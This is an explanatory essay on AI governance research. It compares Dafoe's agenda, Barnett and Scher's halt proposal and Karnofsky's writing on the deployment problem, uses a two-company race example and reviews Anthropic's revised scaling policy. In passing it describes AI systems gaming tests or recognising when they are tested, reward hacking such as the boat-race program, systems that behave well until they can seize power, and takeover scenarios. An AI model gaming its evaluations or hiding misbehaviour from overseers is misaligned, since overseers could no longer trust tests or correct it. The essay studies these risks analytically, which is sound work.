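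The slowest of the four is what Dafoe calls value erosion from competition, which he thinks could happen even if the world escapes the others. Actors repeatedly have to choose between what they ultimately value and what keeps them competitive. Suppose a hundred news sites all value careful reporting, and AI systems let each one publish ten times as many stories if it stops checking them. A site that keeps checking loses readers and income, so it can afford fewer reporters the next year, when it faces the same choice again. Eventually the careful sites have closed or stopped checking, even though each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Every owner would have preferred that all the sites keep checking. The argument depends on the trade-off being steep and recurring. If enough readers paid a little extra for accuracy, careful sites could survive.

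The remaining danger, which Christiano's tree covers in the most detail, is that broadly superhuman systems that aren't fully aligned with human values could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this risk is likely much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, because safety measures plausibly take time and resources.

Dafoe had explained the link more fully in his 2017 talk at EA Global. He passed on a conjecture that alignment might not be very hard for developers who have enough time, because they could test the final system before using it, much as companies test a drug. Under the same conjecture, testing for alignment is almost impossible without enough time. Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead of another, and proper testing takes six months. A rival that hasn't tested at all could overtake it during those six months, so to be sure of staying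 first it has to stop testing after four.

The conjecture depends on having tests that work. One insight Dafoe lists from early safety research is that tests may not be enough, since a system may be too complex for its overseers to judge or intelligent enough to game the tests. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests makes that worry more concrete. If tests can't be trusted, slowing the race helps only if researchers use the extra time to find something better.

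It is also uncertain which races are most dangerous. Dafoe finds it plausible that danger grows as the leader's margin shrinks. If so, leading laboratories should arguably keep their methods from spreading, despite AI researchers' strong tradition of publishing. But he asks whether this claim is robust, citing a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. If that model fits AI better, a leader that guards its secrets to widen the gap could intensify the race.

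Dafoe treats all four risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible, including people in other countries and future generations. He therefore puts institutions at the centre of his agenda, and calls the right ones plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks.

### What Dafoe counts as AI safety

The agenda's nine pages on AI safety begin with a comparison to ordinary engineering. It takes a lot of effort to build bridges that don't fall down and to design hospital procedures that deliver the right drug, so Dafoe thinks it plausible that making powerful AI safe will take substantial effort too. He also cites a survey in which most AI researchers thought superhuman AI was very likely to be beneficial, but most also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He warns that nobody knows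 whether these researchers are good at estimating probabilities.

Simple systems have accidents because they are "too dumb", in Dafoe's phrase. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements. More advanced systems will avoid some of these accidents but have others because they are "too clever". One program that was supposed to win a boat race instead earned its reward by driving in circles. Researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillating circuit and got a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

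He compares this to the problem of getting companies to serve the public through the profit motive. Volkswagen deceived regulators about its cars' emissions, and Enron reported fraudulent profits. These scandals happened even though companies employ people with common sense and regulators are about as intelligent as the people they regulate. A powerful AI system might lack that common sense and be much more intelligent than its overseers. In this comparison, safety looks a lot like governance, because both involve setting a target and stopping a capable agent from meeting it in a harmful way.

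Dafoe then separates accidents, in which a particular system produces an outcome nobody wanted, from systemic risks, which emerge when many actors compete and cooperate. Even if no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one, AI could make an unintended nuclear war more likely by changing the military balance before states have built up new understandings and norms. By 2019, Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot were calling such risks structural and tracing them to sources such as competitive incentives and unclear responsibility.

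Dafoe defines AI safety as the technical field that develops techniques for reducing the risks from advanced AI, including accidents, misuse and systemic, or "emergent," risks. Safety and governance therefore differ in their methods rather than in the risks they address. For example, technical work can reduce the risk of war by making missile detection less prone to false alarms, and a treaty that requires testing can reduce the risk of misalignment.

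Dafoe's account of technical safety covers more than the alignment branch on Christiano's tree. Following a framework by the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues, he lists properties that developers might want in a system. It should behave reliably, even under attack, and people should be able to correct it and understand how it works. It should have a good specification of human values, the property he links to alignment. Developers may also want limits on what it can do and guarantees about its behaviour. OpenAI's decision to cut its most capable models off from the internet had no obvious place on Christiano's tree, but it fits here as a limit on capabilities.

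Governance researchers most need to know what resources safety requires. Dafoe wants them to find the "safety production function", which would show how much safety developers get from a given amount of money, computing power, talent and testing time. He sorts existing opinions by how much they say safety requires compared with the system itself.

| View | Cost of safety, as a share of the system's cost | How Dafoe describes it |
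|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | Modest effort reliably prevents catastrophe |
| Medium | 10–100% | A challenge comparable to nuclear power plants |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100%, perhaps much more | A moon landing without a test launch |

He adds a final view, which is that we don't know.

The price of safety is similar to Christiano's alignment tax, and it depends heavily on what one counts. The imaginary developer spent $9 million on alignment work for a model that cost $150 million. At 6% of the model's cost, safety looks easy. Adding the income lost to the delay and the weaker product raises the figure to $38 million, or 25%, and safety looks of medium difficulty. Dafoe does not settle which measure to use.

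Within the medium range, the outcome depends on incentives. Companies may already have good reasons to avoid disasters, or they may gain them after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. Dafoe notes that the second possibility assumes recoverable accidents will come before an unrecoverable one. Societies may also muddle through with imperfect incentives, as they have with nuclear weapons. In the most pessimistic medium case, overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power make developers too impatient. He thinks this is most likely if reckless development leaves no visible evidence and safety requires a couple of years' extra work on the finished system.

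How hard the governance problem is depends on how much performance developers must give up to make AI safe. If they must give up little, and being slightly better than a rival brings little extra money or power, Dafoe thinks the world can avoid radical changes to its institutions. If they must give up a lot and small advantages bring large rewards, the world may need extreme solutions. If engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, inspectors might be able to check the objectives without learning as many of the developer's secrets, which would make agreements easier to verify.

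### Footnote 56

In footnote 56, attached to the heading of the part on AI safety, Dafoe writes that the terms AI safety and AI governance "can be used as exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" covering everything people must do to make AI beneficial. Under this usage, each piece of that work belongs to exactly one category. Yet the part on AI safety sits inside one of the three clusters of his governance research agenda, which is odd if the categories exclude each other.

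In the footnote's next sentence, Dafoe resolves most of the tension by explaining that he is summarising the aspects of safety that are especially relevant to governance. A health minister needs to know how well a vaccine works, what it costs and how long it takes to produce, but doesn't have to make one. Similarly, working out how to make an AI system accept correction is a safety problem, while working out what that would cost each company, and whether an inspector could tell that a company had done it, is a governance problem. They appear on the same pages because both are about safety.

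Dafoe's use of "exhaustive" is consistent with his statement in the preface that the document is not close to comprehensive. He can claim that all the work falls into two categories without claiming to have listed everything in one of them. His phrase "can be used" also suggests a convenient way of dividing the work rather than a strong claim about its nature.

However, some of the tension remains. Just as scientists have to run trials before the minister can learn how well the vaccine works, safety researchers have to do a lot of research before anyone can estimate how much must be given up for safety. Dafoe also puts some plainly technical work under domestic politics, such as cryptographic methods that could let a government search data for evidence of crime without seeing the data itself. In his 2019 slides, he placed safety in the technical landscape and then listed safety and alignment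 again among the near-term political challenges, next to privacy and fairness.

Another reason to doubt that the two categories are exhaustive is that a beneficial AI also has to be good at something, which Christiano treats as a separate branch. Work that makes a medical system better at diagnosing rare diseases isn't governance, and most people wouldn't call it safety. Dafoe could reply that he defined safety as the technical side of building AI that is beneficial as well as safe. But then a large part of AI research would count as safety, and the category would be much less useful.

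### A governance agenda from 2025

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions for the governance field and the US national security community. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and shifted towards policy and communications from 2023. Unlike Dafoe, they have a clear priority, which is for the world to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development. They expect that the world will eventually need to use it in an international halt.

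They sort most of their questions by four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Besides the off switch and halt, these are a US national project that races for control of AI, a light-touch world much like today's, and a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate each one on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
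|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Three of the columns correspond roughly to Dafoe's risks. Loss of control matches his misalignment, war appears in both lists, and lock-in includes a stable global dictatorship. Misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons with AI, is a new heading, although Dafoe mentioned it elsewhere. Value erosion from competition no longer has a column. Lock-in might include its end result, since it covers any harmful values or conditions that become permanent, but nothing in the table describes the process of erosion.

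The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, so the table sets out their position without testing it. The halt does at least as well as every alternative in every column, so on these ratings even a reader unworried about misalignment would choose it. The disagreement would then be about the drawbacks Barnett and Scher list separately, which are that a halt is difficult to implement and delays AI's benefits. They also rate its risk of lock-in no lower than that of the light-touch world. One reason may be the conflict Dafoe saw between security and autonomy, since a body that can halt AI development everywhere holds a great deal of power.

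Barnett and Scher's agenda covers Dafoe's technical landscape in a section of questions useful in any scenario, including how to forecast what models will be able to do and how the cost of running them is changing. Politics has grown to fill most of the agenda, because each scenario describes how states and companies treat each other. Ideal governance has shrunk the most. Barnett and Scher ask what a successful end would look like in each scenario, but they have no main section on the values that a good world order should serve, or on its constitution.

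The same cluster is missing from recent work at GovAI, the centre Dafoe used to direct. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists six main workstreams: risk management, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design, and the governance of AI agents. Threat modelling falls under the technical landscape. For example, GovAI's researchers asked specialists and forecasters how language models affect the risk of an epidemic, and found that the models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. US policy and economics cover parts of AI politics. Much of the rest fits a fourth heading, "Policy", which Dafoe had added by 2019 for work on turning long-term goals into near-term action.

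This is weak evidence that anyone has decided the long-run questions don't matter. Companies and governments sent GovAI a growing number of requests for advice in 2025, and they are more likely to need help with next year's rules than with a constitution for a world with superintelligence.

Dafoe left open how difficult technical safety is and asked researchers to find out. Barnett and Scher think that AI developers have no robust way of controlling superintelligence, and that loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds it soon. Their position is close to Dafoe's "hard or near impossible" view, and they propose an extreme solution, as he expected people with that view to do. The halt would give safety researchers time, possibly decades, to work out how to proceed. The national project would do safety research itself, and Barnett and Scher ask which research it should have ready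 for AI systems to do once they can automate the work.

Much of the technical work has also moved into governance. MIRI uses the term "technical AI governance" for research on questions such as how governments could monitor AI chips during a halt. In June 2026 its team published a report on verifying restrictions on AI research under an international ban. In September it published another on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The boat-race program that Dafoe had used as an example of a safety problem did this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Dafoe's old university, lists papers on investors and chip manufacturing alongside an agenda for auditing models by examining their internal workings.

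Some technical researchers have moved toward governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists priorities for technical safety research but also arranges them by policy area. The priorities include assessing AI's later effects on society as well as the risk of losing control of it.

The harder cases for footnote 56 are questions that need both kinds of researcher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of how to formulate an AI system's objectives so that they reduce harm to society in many settings without giving institutions perverse incentives. The researchers it proposes for this question include developers' safety and policy teams, independent oversight bodies, and specialists in ethics, political philosophy and alignment. An alignment researcher may know which objectives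 a system can reliably learn, but has no special authority to decide which harms matter most to a society. An oversight body might have that authority but choose an objective that no developer knows how to train into a system.

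## Karnofsky's essays: the deployment problem and issues other than misalignment

Dafoe wanted researchers to have advice ready for a laboratory that expects a breakthrough. In his essays, Karnofsky tries to supply some of that advice and treats misalignment as the largest of several dangers. His advice changed between 2021 and 2026, partly because he came to doubt that AI companies were stuck in a race they all wanted to leave.

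### Caution and competition

In his September 2021 essay on making the best of the century, Karnofsky describes two frames for the problem. In the caution frame, how people develop very powerful AI matters most, and the main danger is haste. In the competition frame, who develops it first matters most, because that government or company could make many of the decisions that follow.

Both frames rest on the same forecast. Karnofsky estimated about a two-in-three chance that AI would radically transform the world by 2100. He expects AI that can automate science and technology to set off an explosion of progress, after which the world could settle into a form that lasts a very long time.

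Under the caution frame, Karnofsky ranks the possible outcomes. The worst is misaligned AI, which would pursue its own objectives and push humanity aside. Next is what he calls adversarial technological maturity, in which people still control the technology but rival coalitions fight or race to expand, each afraid that another will set up a permanent regime. A better outcome is for countries to negotiate limits beforehand. The best is for them to coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. But he notes that a race won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

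Someone who accepts the caution frame might work on trust between the great powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and urge laboratories to think before they publish. Someone who accepts the competition frame might instead bring more investment to AI in less authoritarian countries or help a well-run laboratory go faster. The two frames can also support the same action. A cautious person might want one country to hurry now, so that it has a big enough lead to slow down later.

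The choice between them depends largely on how hard alignment is. Suppose a good future requires both an aligned AI and a leader who decides well. If alignment is hard, the chance of an aligned AI might be 20% and the chance of such a leader 60%, which makes the chance of a good future 12%. A race might raise the chance of such a leader to 70% by putting better people in front, but lower the chance of an aligned AI to 10% by leaving less time for safety. The chance of a good future would then fall to 7%.

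If alignment is easy, the chance of an aligned AI might be 95%, and the same race would cut it to 85%. But the chance of a good future would rise from 57% to 59.5%. So people who agree about who should lead and how a race affects safety can still disagree about whether to race. The calculation also assumes that a race helps the better people win, and Karnofsky expects people to be overconfident about who the better people are.

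Karnofsky couldn't settle the question in 2021 because specialists disagreed so much. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, while others put it above 95%. He therefore gave serious weight to both frames and looked for actions that would help either way. One was alignment research, which could reduce the danger or show how large it was. He also wanted governments with better values, more people in laboratories and governments who took the concern seriously, and research on the open strategic questions.

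Karnofsky still worried that people would overrate competition, because beating a rival is more exciting than avoiding an accidental disaster, and speeding up a laboratory can make a person rich. His later Cold Takes essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, describes how warning a friend about AI can backfire. It is easier to understand that AI will be powerful than why it might be dangerous to its own makers, so the friend may take in only the point about power and go off to help his own side build it first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen several times, and he worries especially about people in national security.

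### The deployment problem

In December 2022, Karnofsky turned to what he called the deployment problem, which faces anyone who may be about to develop extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. He assumes that such AI could arrive this century, that it could have dangerous aims, and that its developer may be unable to tell whether it does. Punishing a system for bad behavior may teach it to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody can stop it. He compares this to King Lear, who had to judge his daughters before they had power over him.

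A company that builds and uses its AI system as fast as it can might cause a global catastrophe, but if it waits, a less careful developer may release a dangerous system first. Even if the company makes its own system safe, it has to decide what to do about others who may still be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which any single mine would kill all the runners.

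Karnofsky hopes that careful companies and governments will together be strong enough to stop careless ones from releasing misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from doing catastrophic harm. This is why he doesn't recommend that careful developers give up. If they did, the most powerful systems would probably belong to people who cared less about the danger.

Karnofsky lists six kinds of action. The first is alignment work, which looks for a safe way to develop powerful AI. He warns that ordinary commercial safety work may not be enough, because a product can satisfy its customers for years and then behave differently once it has the chance to seize power. The second is threat assessment, or finding out how dangerous a system is and showing others. Clear evidence of danger could persuade careless developers to slow down, and evidence of safety would let careful ones move ahead.

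Careful developers can also try to avoid races, for example by agreeing to share safety research or even by merging, although competition law limits what companies may agree to. They can share information selectively, because publishing everything would help careless rivals and publishing nothing would keep useful safety methods from careful ones. For example, they might publish a method that makes systems safer, but show evidence of a dangerous ability only to people who need to see it and guard the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy of it.

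The remaining two actions deal with other people's systems. Global monitoring means finding and stopping dangerous projects worldwide. Karnofsky imagines that companies first promise to meet safety tests, that governments later turn the promises into laws and treaties, and that in an emergency a government may use sanctions, cyberattacks or even force. Defensive deployment means releasing safe systems quickly once they exist. These systems could find security holes before a dangerous system exploits them, help with safety research, and make it harder for misaligned systems to earn money or find allies.

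Defensive deployment is also the easiest of the six to abuse. In principle, a developer should release its system when releasing it is less risky than holding it back. But the developer estimates both risks itself, and it has a strong incentive to think its own system is safer than its rivals'. A company that wanted to release early for profit could give the same explanation as one trying to protect the world.

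The number of developers matters too. Karnofsky says the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of making that effort, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%.

### Two developers

Karnofsky describes two companies that would both like to move slowly, but each fears that the other will get there first. In an imaginary example, two companies called North and South will make $50 billion each if they release their systems together, but if one releases first, it will make $100 billion. Safety work takes a year, so a company that does it while its rival doesn't will come second and make nothing.

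Each company that skips the work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each counts a catastrophe as a $200 billion loss to itself. If only North skips, it expects to make $100 billion minus 10% of $200 billion, which is $80 billion. South makes nothing and bears the same risk, so it expects to lose $20 billion. The table shows each company's expected gain or loss in billions of dollars.

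| | South does the safety work | South skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **North does the safety work** | North 50, South 50 | North −20, South 80 |
| **North skips it** | North 80, South −20 | North 10, South 10 |

North and South face a prisoner's dilemma. North does better by skipping the work, whether or not South does it. If South does the work, North expects 80 by skipping instead of 50, and if South skips, North expects 10 by skipping instead of −20. South reasons the same way, so both skip and expect 10 each. If both had done the work, each would have expected 50, and the world would have faced no risk instead of a 20% risk.

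An agreement could solve the problem, but only if each company could check that the other was keeping it, because each would still gain $30 billion by cheating. A fine of more than $30 billion for skipping safety work would also solve it. Cheaper safety work would too, since the income a careful company loses to delay is part of what Christiano calls the alignment tax.

Skipping the safety work always brings a company an extra $50 billion and adds 10 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the company counts the catastrophe as a loss of less than $500 billion. A disaster that killed everyone would surely be worse than that. A company that believed these odds and gave the disaster anything like its full weight would do the safety work whatever its rival did. The example therefore also depends on companies ignoring harm to other people or not believing in the danger.

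### Power, persuasion and digital people

Karnofsky thought that developing AI safely would leave other issues open. In the Cold Takes post *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he asks how else powerful AI could make a lasting difference to the future. He leaves out problems that AI would only bring forward, since people could deal with those as they came, and finds five issues besides misalignment.

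One of these issues is power imbalances. Suppose AI makes scientific progress 1,000 times faster. A country that gets it three months before its rivals could gain 250 years of progress on them, and might dominate them as a few European states once dominated much of the world. Countries of equal strength could agree in advance to share territory and resources, but Karnofsky doesn't know how anyone would enforce this and hasn't seen much research on it. He also worries about the opposite danger, that powerful AI will spread too widely before anyone has assessed it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which better tools let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions of people.

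Another issue is the early applications of AI. AI may become good at some tasks before it speeds up science, and the order could matter. If the first powerful systems are persuasion tools, they might damage society before anyone can benefit from new medicines. People might be able to change this by using early systems for education and for finding out what is true. In the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky gave the further example of AI companions, which might replace human relationships much as junk food replaces a decent meal. If 1% or 10% of the population became completely loyal to their companions, a misaligned AI would have human allies from the start.

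The strangest issue on the list is new forms of intelligent life, such as AI systems that deserve rights or detailed computer simulations of people. Existing law isn't ready for either. In a country with 40 million voters, someone could copy a single digital person 50 million times overnight and win the election, unless the law restricted copying or voting. Someone could also create billions of minds that were certain to support one ideology, or that suffered a great deal. Karnofsky wants good principles in place before these beings multiply, because such principles may be much harder to introduce afterwards. None of Dafoe's four catastrophes covers the welfare of such beings.

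He also points to policies and norms that may persist while technology changes quickly. For example, a society might go on treating animals as well or as cruelly after the explosion of progress as it does today. This could be a reason to improve attitudes now. But he isn't convinced by the version of this argument that calls for a universal basic income before AI causes mass unemployment. He doubts that unemployment will be such a big problem, and he doesn't see why the policy would be easier to pass today than after people had lost their jobs.

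The last issue is the speed of change. Societies may adapt badly to very rapid change, even change for the better, and agreements or regulation could slow it down. Speed makes the other issues on the list worse because people have less time to respond to each. Slowing down would also help with misalignment, so this issue belongs partly to the caution frame.

Karnofsky calls his discussion "very unsatisfying" and guesses that he has covered only a small part of the topic. He writes mostly about misalignment because he thinks misaligned AI is likely by default and hard to prevent, but that there are realistic ways to avoid it, and that the odds of avoiding it improve as more people understand the risk. He also thinks misalignment gets too little attention compared with the easier worry that the wrong people will build AI first.

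He is also most confident that it would be bad if AI systems defeated humanity, and good if good decision-makers made the key decisions. He finds it hard to be confident about which digital beings should have rights or which applications should come first. Choosing a project by how sure one is of the goal is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much each issue matters. Nobody knows yet what a good law on digital people would look like, and that could equally be a reason for more people to work on it.

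Even the idea about good decision-makers is hard to use, because nobody can test in advance what a person would do with enormous power. Karnofsky suggests that people should arguably trust a company more if it is willing to hurt its own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk, a test that became relevant to his employer in 2026.

### Four plays

By 2023, Karnofsky had a more practical list, which he set out in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He called it a playbook because he thought the word "plan" implied that humanity would certainly fail unless several unlikely things went right. He thought there was a real chance of avoiding disaster even if safety research hardly grew, and that each success would improve the odds even without the others.

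| Play | Modest success | Great success | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Developers train early systems with more accurate feedback, or catch a system hiding its bad behaviour | A cheap method that works even on systems far beyond human ability | AI may outgrow its supervisors too quickly |
| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies adopt a rough, voluntary safety standard | Governments make it law and enforce it abroad | Companies may get round it, or it may slow only the careful ones |
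| A careful, successful AI lab | Money for safety research, and practices that others copy | A lead of several months, which the lab spends on safety | Its leaders may not be as careful as they seem |
| Information security | It becomes difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a model | Little more, except in far-fetched cases | Determined states may steal it anyway |

In this scheme, the deployment problem comes after what Karnofsky calls the initial alignment problem, making roughly human-level AI safe for the first time. Safe AI is then possible, but someone may still release a dangerous system. He hopes the safe systems will do a large share of the safety research and help people monitor everyone else. A few months' lead could then be worth years of human work.

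The same reasoning supports the play on security. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a thief who steals a model's weights can train away the safety measures its makers built in. He doesn't expect perfect protection from state hackers. But if stealing the weights takes them several extra months, the careful developer may have a better system by then.

The careful lab is the most controversial play. Karnofsky admits that AI companies can do almost unlimited harm, and that until systems become truly dangerous, a company can always say it has to go fast now to do good later. He says he knows of no failsafe way to judge whether a lab's leaders deserve trust. He also discloses that his wife owns a lot of shares in Anthropic. His argument is still worth considering on its merits, but it suits his financial interests.

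Another weakness of standards is that a company may refuse to join. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky said that an AI company might promise not to build or release a dangerous system until it could show the system was safe. When Wiblin asked what would happen if a rival refused to join, Karnofsky suggested a clause that would let a company go ahead if the rival was about to build such a system anyway. Wiblin replied that the craziest company could then lead all the others into building dangerous systems. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real concern, but asked what the alternative was, since without the clause the standard might only slow careful companies down.

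Karnofsky also considered what would happen if the leading companies kept to a standard for a few years, nobody else joined, and they had to drop it. He didn't want that outcome, but thought the effort would still have been worthwhile because the companies would have had a commercial reason to pass safety tests during those years.

### A race that people want to run

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said he found it "really weird" to describe the AI race as a coordination problem. He had already written in the playbook that most people pushing AI forward don't believe in the extreme risks or don't care about them. He thinks they don't want to slow down even if everyone else does, and that some might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful company in history.

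In the two-developer example, suppose South thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero. By its own estimate, it makes $50 billion if both companies do the safety work and $50 billion if both skip it, so an agreement is worth nothing to South. If the work costs even $1 million, South prefers the race. If North drops out, South expects to make the whole $100 billion. Karnofsky thinks rivals would react this way if Anthropic stopped, and would also find it easier to hire people who want to win.

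Karnofsky thinks AI progress would slow a little if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, because fewer skilled people would be working on it. But he thinks the world would be worse off overall, since those who remained would care less about safety. He would rather have a careful company stay near the front, find safety measures that add little burden, and pressure rivals to copy them. The company could also publish what it learned about its own models.

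Whether this reduces risk depends on how likely others are to copy the safety measures. In the earlier example, North and South each add 10 points of risk if they skip the safety work. If North leaves the race, only South's 10% risk remains. If North stays and uses a cheap safety measure that cuts its own contribution to 2 points, the total is 12%, more than if it had left. But if South copies the measure, the total falls to 4%. Staying therefore lowers the expected risk only if South has more than a one in four chance of copying the measure. This calculation leaves out some of the benefits Karnofsky hopes for, such as help from safe systems in stopping dangerous ones. It also leaves out the risk that North's presence makes South go faster.

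Karnofsky hopes that AI companies will copy one another, partly because of what happened in campaigns for farm animals. When Open Philanthropy paid campaigners to ask food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, a few agreed and many others followed. He says that perhaps half of the companies, or a little more, have kept their promises. The campaigns worked because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. AI companies might give in to the same pressure, but campaigners would find it harder to check whether they had kept their word than to check whether hens are in cages. Karnofsky's own account of the deployment problem assumes that a dangerous AI system may look perfectly safe.

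He said the aim of companies working this way was to make the situation better, not good. He saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, because everyone would have to follow the same rules. On a scale from 0 to 10, he rated humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0, but he still put the odds that things would go well at roughly even.

### Pausing alone and slowing down together

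Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a promise of the kind that Karnofsky and Wiblin had discussed. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the policy required the company to put costly safeguards in place or even pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped many of the earlier commitments. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of these was a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

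GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Karnofsky led the development of the new version, although he hadn't worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would be so expensive.

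The second argument is more original, and it's a serious objection to any policy a company enforces on itself. Suppose a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and the policy requires a pause that will cost $5 billion. The managers who decide whether the test was reliable also have to pay for the pause. An outside auditor could decide instead, though Karnofsky had told Wiblin in 2023 that auditors struggle because a company knows its own models much better than they do.

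In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the old text warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. In the comments, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that the reader should hold the company to it. Readers also questioned whether Karnofsky had been consistent, since he had earlier written a report in favour of "if-then" commitments.

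If he is right about his rivals, the new policy makes sense. A pause by Anthropic alone would mostly shift customers to companies that weren't worried, like South in the example. If Anthropic had a long lead, it could do the safety work and still finish first, so it would lose much less by pausing. But a policy of pausing only with a long lead gives little protection in a close race, which is where Dafoe thought the danger might be greatest.

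By Karnofsky's own test, the change also gives outsiders less reason to trust Anthropic. He had suggested trusting companies that were willing to hurt their own chances of leading. The old policy was some evidence of that willingness, although it left room for revision. The new policy may still be wiser.

In September, the heads of the leading AI companies began to talk about slowing down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment.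 Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right.

These statements fit the original two-developer example better than Karnofsky's 2025 account, because they came from rivals who said they wanted to slow down if others did too. But they are weak evidence of what any of the companies would do, because this is easy to say, and a company that only wanted its competitors to slow down would say the same thing.

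Mark Zuckerberg is closer to the rivals Karnofsky described. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, which shows he has some concern for safety. But an agreement that left Meta out would give the other companies a reason to leave, since Meta could win their customers while they waited.

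Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators in. This is a much weaker commitment than promising to wait, but it could still be a useful start. In the two-developer example, each company would gain $30 billion by secretly breaking an agreement, so neither can rely on the other's word. Evaluators working inside both companies could tell each whether the other had done the safety work.

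## Whether solved alignment would be enough, and how much risk lies elsewhere

Suppose outside evaluators found that every powerful AI system was trying to do what its operator wants. Christiano, Dafoe and Karnofsky would all still see danger, and Christiano has tried to estimate how much.

A condition is necessary for a goal if nobody can reach the goal without it. It is sufficient if meeting it guarantees the goal. A valid passport is necessary for boarding an international flight but not sufficient, because the passenger also needs a ticket. A taxi may be sufficient for getting to the airport but isn't necessary if there is a train.

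Whether alignment is necessary or sufficient depends on the goal. People who worry about AI usually want to avoid human extinction, avoid an AI takeover, or reach a very good future, and achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Christiano defines a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping. He thinks many people might survive a takeover. A war fought with obedient AI weapons could kill everyone without any takeover, and a permanent dictatorship could avoid both extinction and takeover and still be a terrible future.

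| Goal | Is alignment sufficient? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding AI takeover | Almost, if every powerful system is aligned and stays aligned | No, because people could decide not to build such systems |
| Avoiding extinction | No, because people could still fight a catastrophic war | No, for the same reason, and because some takeovers might spare people |
| Reaching a very good future | No, because people could still choose badly | Perhaps, if a very good future needs powerful AI |

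"Solved" can also mean either that somebody knows how to align a powerful system or that every powerful system is in fact aligned. If only the know-how exists, a careless developer can ignore it, which is Karnofsky's deployment problem, and even a takeover remains possible. The arguments below assume the second meaning, because it makes a stronger case that solved alignment would be enough.

The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. In 2022 the alignment researcher Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence aligned with humanity's ideal preferences would guarantee at least 95% of the future's potential value. If alignment means pursuing what people would want after ideal reflection, it's close to sufficient by definition. Christiano's intent alignment is a much weaker condition, since the operator's wishes can be as foolish or cruel as anyone else's.

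### Obedient systems and harmful wishes

The argument that intent alignment isn't sufficient has four premises:

1. An aligned system tries to do what its operators want.
2. Some operators will want harmful things, or different operators will want things that conflict.
3. Some systems will be powerful enough for those wishes to cause a catastrophe.
4. Nothing outside the systems will reliably prevent it.

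If all four are true, a catastrophe remains possible even when every system is aligned. The argument doesn't show that one is likely.

The force of the premise about operators depends on who the operators are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals a system shares. If the target is a general and his staff, the system gives everyone else's interests no independent weight. If the target includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it to be harmed in this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a wide enough target defeats the purely conceptual argument, so they ask whether the techniques developers actually use make misuse easier.

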